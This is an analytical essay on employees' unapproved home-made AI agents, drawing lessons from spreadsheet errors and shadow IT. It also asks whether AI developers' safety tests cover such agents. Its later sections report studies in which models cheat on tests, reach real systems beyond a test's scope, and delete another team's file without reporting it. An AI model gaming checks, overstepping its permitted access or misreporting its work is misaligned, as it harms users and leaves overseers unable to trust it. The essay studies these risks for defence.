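Accounting scandals later gave American companies a legal reason to check their spreadsheets. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting, so a company whose accounts depend on spreadsheets has to consider those too. For most large companies, an outside auditor must also assess the controls. Management can't call them effective if it finds even one "material" weakness, meaning one that could let a major misstatement through.

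Companies complained about the cost of detailed testing and documentation. In 2006 and 2007, regulators moved from checklists to a risk-based approach, in which companies concentrate on the spreadsheets that matter most to the accounts (Leon, Abraham and Kalbers, 2010, *Beyond Regulatory Compliance for Spreadsheet Controls*). That makes sense for a company with thousands of files, but the company first has to know which ones matter.

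Spreadsheet testing was weak when the law was new. Panko polled finance professionals during a 2005 webcast, and about 800 answered each question. About 88% said their company used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting, but only 16% said it tested nearly all of them. Panko and Ordway add that most respondents who reported testing meant looking over the spreadsheet, not checking it cell by cell.

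In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told American banks to keep an inventory of their models and have each one validated by people who hadn't built it. A spreadsheet could count as a model if it turned data into estimates. JPMorgan approved its faulty risk spreadsheets less than ten months later.

The Bank of England's SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, has similar aims. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The Bank of England expects these banks to identify and rank their models, put senior people in charge of them, and have them independently validated. An agent like the accounts clerk's might not count as a model under either set of rules, because it sends reminders and doesn't estimate anything.

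No study seems to have measured spreadsheet errors at the same organizations before and after any of these controls. The closest thing to a long record is *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026), which analyzed 121 public failures from 1995 to 2026. Wrong formulas, typing mistakes and badly handled data caused 71 of them, and all three appeared in every period.

The collection includes 16 incidents from before 2010 and 42 from 2020 onward, which shows that the old mistakes survived decades of guidance, even at institutions with plenty of money for checking. The increase doesn't show that spreadsheets got worse, because people used more of them and journalists may have reported more failures. It also doesn't show that the controls failed, since nobody knows how many errors companies caught before they did harm.

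### Five predictions and the agent cases

**Most home-made agents will contain a fault, but few of the faults will be costly.** If 2% of lines contain a fault, a 50-line script has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A chatbot wrote the clerk's script, so a rate measured in human programmers may not apply. But the clerk also had to describe the job, and nobody else checked whether the description was complete. An agent that follows the description perfectly will still annoy a customer if the clerk forgot to mention an agreed payment plan.

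No one has audited a sample of home-made agents, so the agent cases can't confirm either half of this prediction. OpenClaw's hundreds of confirmed security flaws show that a popular agent can have many faults, but researchers were looking hard for them. The public incidents, such as the deleted emails and the canceled gym booking, became known because they caused trouble. Like a collection of spreadsheet disasters, they show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

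Of the 121 spreadsheet incidents that Thorne and Collins analyzed, 32 involved a type of failure that didn't require a wrong calculation. In the worst of these, hidden rows in a British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. The Vercel breach likewise required no mistake by the agent, because the intruder needed only the access that an employee had granted. An employer that looks only for agents with bugs would miss this danger.

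**Organizations will discover many shadow agents only when the agents fail, when somebody else takes over the work, or when the builder wants to share them.** Fürstenau and colleagues say that a reorganization, a major IT change or a breakdown often exposes a shadow system. One bank, for example, discovered a market-data system during a reorganization.

Spreadsheet errors can go unnoticed in the same way. Edinburgh's new children's hospital had to delay its opening because of an error that had been in a ventilation spreadsheet for eight years. Repairs cost £16 million.

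The agent cases fit this prediction only partly. The Australian operator that learned of its employees' retrieval systems when they wanted to share them fits well, and Vercel disclosed its employee's connection to Context.ai only after a breach. But the security company Permiso found OpenClaw by monitoring its customers, without waiting for anything to fail, and Valere learned of one employee's interest because the employee posted about it. The history is also biased, because researchers can't describe the discovery of systems that were never discovered.

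The shadow IT record supports the prediction that bans will move use out of sight less clearly than people often suggest. Many analysts keep private stores of company data in spreadsheets, known as "spreadmarts". Leon and colleagues report that 80% of IT professionals wanted to get rid of them, while 60% to 80% of the analysts and managers affected considered them a good solution. Spreadmarts usually kept spreading even when executives ordered their elimination.

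That is evidence that employees carry on after a ban, but not that they hide what they are doing. Some spreadmarts may have remained visible because nobody enforced the order. Klotz and colleagues advise against banning all shadow IT, partly because a ban could discourage employees from innovating. They accept that a strict ban may be reasonable for critical processes and heavily regulated businesses.

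The agent cases lack before-and-after counts, so they don't show whether bans work either. If reported use falls after an employer bans agents, that doesn't prove the ban worked.

**Organizations will absorb the useful shadow agents.** After discovery, 12 of the 27 shadow systems continued under the IT department or the business unit, and 11 more were replaced. The nearest parallels for agents involve products. OpenAI, Red Hat and NVIDIA helped create a version of OpenClaw for companies after many employers had banned the original, and Samsung introduced some of the services it had once prohibited. Nobody has published a study of what happened to individual home-made agents after employers found them.

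Agents may be easier to replace than older shadow systems. Canale and Soulis cite press reports of a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with coding agents. If building software is that easy, an IT department that finds the clerk's script can write a better one instead of repairing it. The clerk should still be involved. In one of the German cases, a company successfully replaced a database partly because the employee who had built it helped with the new one.

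**Owners will leave.** If 15% of employees change jobs or leave each year, 39% of agents will have lost their builder after three years, assuming that builders move as often as everyone else and the agents last that long. Builders who leave can take with them knowledge that they never put in the agent's instructions. In 2026, organizers ran Australia's Hobart Cup horse race about 37 meters short after the experienced staff who knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction had left.

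The agent cases include no published example of harm from an agent whose builder had left. But Microsoft has a filter for agents without an owner, which suggests that it expects its customers to have such agents.

### Where agents differ from spreadsheets

Spreadsheet research is a poor guide to how much harm faults do when an agent acts without review. A wrong number in a spreadsheet usually does nothing until a person uses it. Some developers told Powell and colleagues that they knew a formula "wasn't quite right" but that it gave the right answer. They could tolerate the fault because they looked at the result. When the clerk's agent misreads a payment, it sends the customer a reminder before anyone has looked at the result.

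The clerk could restore that check by having the agent save drafts instead of sending emails. This would make the agent much more like a spreadsheet, but reviewing the drafts would take up part of the Monday morning the agent was meant to free up. The check would also weaken if the clerk began approving drafts without reading them.

**Agents vary from run to run.** A correct formula gives the correct answer every time it gets the same data, unless someone changes it. A language model can respond differently to the same invoice on different days. Suppose it misreads one invoice in 200, at random. In a batch of 140, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁰, or about 50%. The clerk could check every email one Monday, find them all correct, and still have about a 50% chance of a mistake the next week.

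Testing an agent once therefore reveals less than testing a spreadsheet once. The clerk would need to run the agent on many old invoices and compare its decisions with the correct ones. Using ordinary code for the steps that never need judgment, such as subtracting the due date from today's date, would also help.

**Outsiders can steer an agent through what it reads.** Spreadsheets can carry malicious code, but only one of the 121 incidents in the public collection was an attack carried out through a spreadsheet. Agents that read email or web pages are open to prompt injection whenever they run. Canale and Soulis cite tests in which agents with tools followed planted instructions in a substantial share of cases. An employer can learn almost nothing about this risk from spreadsheet error rates, because they measure accidents and attackers can choose their targets.

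Hidden data becomes more dangerous too. A person who opens a workbook doesn't see its hidden rows, but a script usually reads them along with the rest of the file. If the clerk's agent read a customer list with hidden notes about disputes, it could quote those notes in an email even though the clerk had never seen them.

**The model can change without the employee doing anything.** A provider can update the model behind the name a script uses, or retire an old version and break the script. Software updates also affect spreadsheets, and one reinsurance company in the German study replaced a shadow system when it moved to a new version of Excel. But Excel updates rarely change the result of an existing formula, while a new model may respond differently to the same instruction. An agent can therefore develop a fault years after its builder last touched it, perhaps after the builder has left.

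Other differences make agents easier to manage than spreadsheets. Excel was already on nearly every office computer and worked offline, so a company could hardly block it or see who was building what. Every agent, by contrast, needs a model, and much of the traffic to models goes to a few large providers. A company can block the best-known AI services on its network, which would probably stop a well-meaning clerk.

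That advantage is limited. Canale and Soulis describe resellers that offer hundreds of models through one connection, relays that pass requests on under an unrelated web address, and models that run on the laptop itself. Many agents let users switch between these routes by changing one setting. A determined employee can therefore get around a block, as can one who follows a chatbot's suggestion to change the setting to fix a connection error.

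Employers could make better use of this dependence on providers by giving staff API keys on a company account. If the clerk used a company key instead of a private one, the employer would see that someone in accounts was running a script every Monday, even if the clerk never registered it. Most employees would also prefer a free key that arrives within an hour to paying for their own.

**Agents can keep a record of their work.** An ordinary spreadsheet cell shows a number but not how it got there, while an agent's program can log each step. The log would help the clerk's successor only if the program saved it where the company could find it, and the saved log might contain every invoice the agent has read.

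AI can also review agents and spreadsheets much more cheaply than human inspectors can. Sarbanes-Oxley pushed companies to choose a few important spreadsheets to check because checking them all cost too much, but an employer could have a model check every script it finds. Thorne and Collins are cautious about AI's help with spreadsheets because models gave plausible but wrong answers on complex tasks in earlier tests. Those tests date from 2023 to 2025, and current models are far more capable.

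If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. An AI reviewer is unlikely to be that independent if the same model wrote the script, since it may overlook the same faults. It also can't spot a missing rule that exists only in the clerk's memory, such as where the horse race starts, unless someone tells it.

### Which predictions survive

The prediction most likely to hold for agents is that their owners will leave, because it depends on people changing jobs and not on how agents work. Agents make the problem worse, since a model update can introduce a new fault after everyone who understood the script has left. Some agents will be easier to get rid of than an old spreadsheet, though, because a script that a clerk pays for by credit card will stop when the card expires.

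The prediction that employers will discover shadow agents late holds for home-made scripts, which leave few traces. It is weaker for well-known products and for services with an OAuth grant, because an employer can look for those before anything goes wrong. An employer that never looks will probably learn about them the same ways companies learned about shadow IT.

Organizations will probably absorb useful agents too, but they may keep the task and replace the agent. An IT department has less reason to keep a clerk's script when it can build a replacement in an afternoon. Replacing the script will be harder if several departments have come to depend on it, as it was with widely used shadow systems.

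The claim that bans drive agents out of sight is unproven. Older evidence shows that employees often ignored orders to give up useful spreadsheets, but agents are easier to block than Excel. A written ban alone will probably fail in many workplaces, but technical blocks together with a good alternative might work better than they did for spreadsheets.

Faults will probably be common in home-made agents. It is reasonable to assume that few will cause serious harm if an agent only reads files or writes drafts, because a person can still catch the mistake. That assumption is much weaker for an agent that can send messages, delete files or make payments without approval.

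Researchers could test this with the method Powell and colleagues used on spreadsheets. They could collect 25 home-made agents from several companies, run each one repeatedly on copies of old records, and ask its builder which unexpected actions were mistakes and what each would have cost. The builders would need a promise that they wouldn't get into trouble, or the sample would contain only agents that employers already knew about.

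## Whether model developers' safety assurances cover shadow agents

Nobody has tested a sample of home-made agents, but the companies that develop the models inside them test those models at length and publish the results. An employer might hope that these safety assurances also cover a clerk's script. One argument that they don't goes like this:

1. A developer's safety assurance rests on tests of a model in particular configurations, meaning the instructions, tools, permissions, data and safeguards around it.
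2. Shadow agents run in other configurations.
3. A model's behavior depends on its configuration.
4. The developer can't see how a shadow agent's configuration differs from the tested ones, and can't correct for the difference.
5. So the assurance doesn't carry over to shadow agents.

If the premises hold, a developer's tests can't establish that a shadow agent is safe, but they may still provide some evidence of how it will behave.

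The argument also applies to many approved agents. An invoice agent that an IT department builds, registers and assigns to an owner also runs in a configuration the model's developer never tested, and approved agents at Meta and AWS have gone wrong. But the IT department can test its agent before using it, whereas only the clerk could test the clerk's script, and the clerk tried it out on real customers.

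### What developers test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed recent example of a safety assurance. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it runs to 186 pages and covers three catastrophic risks: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A report on such risks would not normally cover a problem like a leaked payroll file.

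Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The report makes eight main claims about it. Anthropic doesn't rate them by how well they would carry over to someone else's agent, but their content suggests large differences:

| Anthropic's claim | How much it depends on who runs the agent |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Little, because an employee's script uses the same model |
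| Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely | Little, for the same reason |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | A lot, because an employee's script may create a new context |
| Catastrophic harm from misalignment in internal use is mostly likely to be mitigated | Almost entirely, because the safeguards are Anthropic's own |
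| Catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated | A lot, because outside users choose the tools and permissions |

Some of Anthropic's safety assurances rest on tested configurations, but others are about the model itself and apply to a shadow agent about as well as to any other agent.

An appendix to the report describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models. It covers automated checks of past activity, reviews of code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers that block some actions. An agent running on a clerk's laptop has none of these safeguards unless the clerk or the employer adds them.

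METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also concentrated on agents inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed those at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This focus seems sensible for studying catastrophic risks, since an agent inside an AI company might be able to interfere with the development of later models, but it leaves agents in other organizations largely unexamined.

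In October, METR published an outside check on Anthropic's claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

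Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which would be more worrying if the review had been flattering. The reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions and Anthropic redacted nothing.

Their reason for agreeing matters more for shadow agents than their verdict. A model that can't do something can't do it in the clerk's script either, unless the script's tools make up for the weakness. Anthropic's monitoring, by contrast, protects only where Anthropic runs it. But an assurance based on limited capability stops holding as models improve.

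Public information about finished agents is scarcer. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 agents and found that most of their developers shared little about safety and evaluations. An agent that an employee builds has no vendor to publish such information.

### Which shadow agents run in untested configurations

A programmer who installs Claude Code against company policy runs the same program as a colleague who has permission. If both keep the default settings and use it on similar code, Anthropic's tests of the product are equally relevant to both. The premise that shadow agents run in untested configurations is therefore more plausible for home-made scripts than for well-known products. A well-known product can still run in a configuration very different from any its maker tested, for example if the programmer turns off permission requests and connects it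 to a personnel database.

People who build agents, even professionals, don't always know what configuration they have created. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. As is standard for such tests, the models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

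The clerk could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the clerk gives the agent a tool that runs any command and tells it that the folder holds spare copies of the invoices, when it holds the originals. The agent might then delete files that it would otherwise have left alone. Anthropic's partner built tests for a living and still got the setup wrong, so an accounts clerk is unlikely to do better.

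### How much behavior depends on configuration

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions can't be answered without knowing where and how people will use the model. In one of their examples, a phishing email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm comes from the page it links to, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse to write emails at all.

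Payment reminders raise the same difficulty. A model could write the same polite message for the clerk and for a fraudster who has changed the bank details on the invoices.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also accept that models should refuse to produce some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider testing or aligning models useless. But an honest employee's agent is much more likely to cause an accident than to be involved in misuse, and this debate doesn't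 settle how much configuration matters for accidents.

The experiments in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) give more direct evidence. They tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. Many models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files instead of solving the challenges. With the baseline instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated.

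Kouremetis then told the models to solve the challenges legitimately. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the testing system.

A few extra sentences therefore made a large difference to the same models on the same tasks, and a clerk might never think to include them. But stricter instructions increased cheating in four models, which is a reason to be careful with homemade rules. That increase may be partly chance, because the study's 1,518 runs work out at one for each combination of model, challenge and instructions, which gave each model only 23 tries under each version.

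Another test removed the usual cyber safeguards instead of adding instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations.

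This is good evidence that a recent model can behave badly in some configurations, but weaker evidence about what the safeguards would have prevented, because measuring that requires comparable runs with the safeguards on. The 21% figure also doesn't apply to an invoice agent, which has nothing to break into.

Good training might make a model behave well even in configurations that nobody tested, and Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A developer could therefore report an excellent score that is a poor guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

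In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic overall in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. An employer can expect some of a well-trained model's good behavior to carry over to the clerk's script, but can't tell how much without testing the script.

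### What the provider can see

A developer that hosts its model can see some of a shadow agent's configuration. If a clerk's script uses the model to send emails, the developer receives everything the script sends to the model, and may therefore see much more of the agent than the clerk's manager does. It can also act before the script emails anyone. It could filter the agent's requests, have the model refuse them, or suspend the account.

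But the provider lacks the facts that would reveal a mistake. It can't tell from those requests that the employer never approved the agent, that the clerk's login also opens the payroll files, or that the clerk moved to purchasing last month.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a provider can identify misuse much more easily by reviewing an account's past activity than by building safety into the model. An account may have made hundreds of requests, which together reveal more than any one of them. They also wrote that developers had published too little to show how well this monitoring worked.

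It probably works better against criminals than against honest mistakes. A criminal's account may contain many suspicious requests, but the clerk's would contain a batch of polite reminders every Monday, which is what a well-run accounts department would also produce.

Providers may not know which requests come from the same agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had no reliable way to group separate API requests into a single agent's sessions.

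A developer can miss incidents even in records of its own tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have had internet access during a cyber test, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up only in August, when staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

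Anthropic's search was thorough in the end, but Anthropic knew what to look for, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. A transcript has no similar sign that an employer hasn't approved an agent. Automated reviewers can also miss misbehavior that a transcript does show. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a language model to find cheating in complete records of its tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

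Anthropic's risk report includes an "instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources", according to the contents list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. If even a company that develops and studies agents has reported such a case, an ordinary employer shouldn't assume that the provider is monitoring agents on its behalf.

The provider sees less if the employee goes through one of the resellers that Canale and Soulis describe, since many customers' requests may arrive through the reseller's account. It sees nothing if the model runs entirely on the employee's laptop. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version but can't make the employee install it. The claim that developers can neither see nor correct the difference is therefore true for local models.

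### Fixes that reach agents nobody has listed

A model developer can make a shadow agent safer without knowing it exists. Microsoft did something similar with Power Apps, its low-code tool for building business applications. In 2021, the security company UpGuard reported that 47 organizations had exposed 38 million records through websites built with the tool. The setting that restricted who could read the data was off by default, and many builders had evidently not turned it on. Microsoft then changed the default, so the setting was on for new sites even if neither their builders nor their IT departments knew about the risk.

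An update to a hosted model can work the same way. If a provider makes a model better at ignoring instructions hidden in emails, every script that uses the model gets the improvement, including scripts that no employer has discovered. An employer can't reach those scripts through an inventory. This is a strong reply to the claim that developers can't correct anything, and for shadow agents built on hosted models, the only good answer I see is to point out its limits.

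A company can fix only what it supplies. Microsoft controlled both the Power Apps websites and the settings that protected their data. The model's provider doesn't control the clerk's tools or login, so it can't remove the agent's access to the finance drive. The maker of a desktop agent can do more. For example, OpenClaw's developers could protect new users who never read the documentation by turning on the sandbox by default.

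Someone also has to find the fault before anyone can fix it. UpGuard could find the exposed records because anyone on the internet could read them. If the clerk's agent sends reminders to customers who have already paid, the only outsiders who notice are the customers, and they will complain to the clerk's employer rather than the model's provider.

### Three assurances that carry over differently

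In this argument, "the assurance" combines at least three assurances that developers and employers care about: that people can't use the model to cause a catastrophe, that the model won't misbehave by itself, and that an agent will handle the employer's data safely.

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse cover shadow agents well when the provider runs the model and applies the same filters to every account. An employee's script that asked for help with a biological weapon would then face the same safeguards as an approved product. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, puts the chance that a single attempted attack gets past the biological-weapons safeguards at 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Whether an agent is listed in the employer's inventory makes little difference to these figures. Local models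 are the exception, because the user may be able to remove the safeguards.

The assurance about misaligned behavior partly carries over. What a developer learns about a model's capabilities and training is still relevant to the clerk's script, though less so the more unusual the script is. The developer's own monitoring isn't relevant to the script. The claims in Anthropic's risk report are also mostly about catastrophes. If an agent deletes a year of invoices, the employer has a serious problem, but the deletion doesn't contradict anything Anthropic claimed.

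The model's developer can't guarantee **safe handling of the employer's data**, even for an approved agent. It can promise to store and use the data it receives in certain ways, but the terms depend on the account, and the clerk is using a private one. The developer can't know which of the company's files are confidential or who may receive them. Only the employer can decide that, and it can't limit an agent's access accordingly if it doesn't know the agent exists.

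Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this kind of loss "assurance erosion". Rules for critical infrastructure depend on operators being able to identify their systems, observe what those systems do, and reconstruct events after an incident. Staff who use unapproved AI undermine all three abilities, even if they cause no incident. The operator can then appear to comply without having the records to prove it. The researchers developed the idea from interviews about chatbots, but it fits agents better because an agent can change the records as well as read them.

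So the original argument is wrong about catastrophic misuse of hosted models, partly right about misaligned behavior, and right about the employer's data. The assurance about data is probably the one most employers need.

### What test results would mean for 500 agents

Gray Swan also tests for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success but defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files that programmers use to build software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. An employer would care about this even though it is far from catastrophic.

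Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Suppose a company has 500 shadow agents, and each runs 20 times a day. That makes 10,000 runs. If the agents cheated as often as they did in the tests, the daily totals would be:

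- With GPT-6.2 Astra: 10,000 × 0.008 = 80 cases
- With Gemini 3.8 Flash: 10,000 × 0.628 = 6,280 cases

The rates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%, or 120 to 780 cases a day.

These totals are not forecasts, because Gray Swan's scenarios are tests for cheating, not a sample of what employees ask agents to do, although Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary. Much office work gives an agent no chance to cheat. If only one run in 50 did, the totals would fall to about 2 and 126 a day. Many of those cases would also be harmless, and some of the others would be hard to notice. The right adjustment is unknown because nobody has measured how often agents cheat in everyday office work.

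The differences between models are more useful than the totals because an employer that approves agents can choose the model, while employees may pick whatever is cheap or familiar. The four open-weight models in the test, whose files anyone can download, had cheating rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. Employees who choose a downloadable model to keep company data on their own laptops may therefore get an agent that cheats more.

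A model that rarely cheats isn't necessarily safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection. The better model for the clerk's agent might depend on whether the agent reads customers' replies.

An employer can influence which models shadow agents use without finding the agents. If it issues company API keys, it can limit them to models that did well in the tests most relevant to its employees' work. A clerk's agent that uses one of these keys is still an untested script with too much access, but it runs on a model that someone has compared with others.
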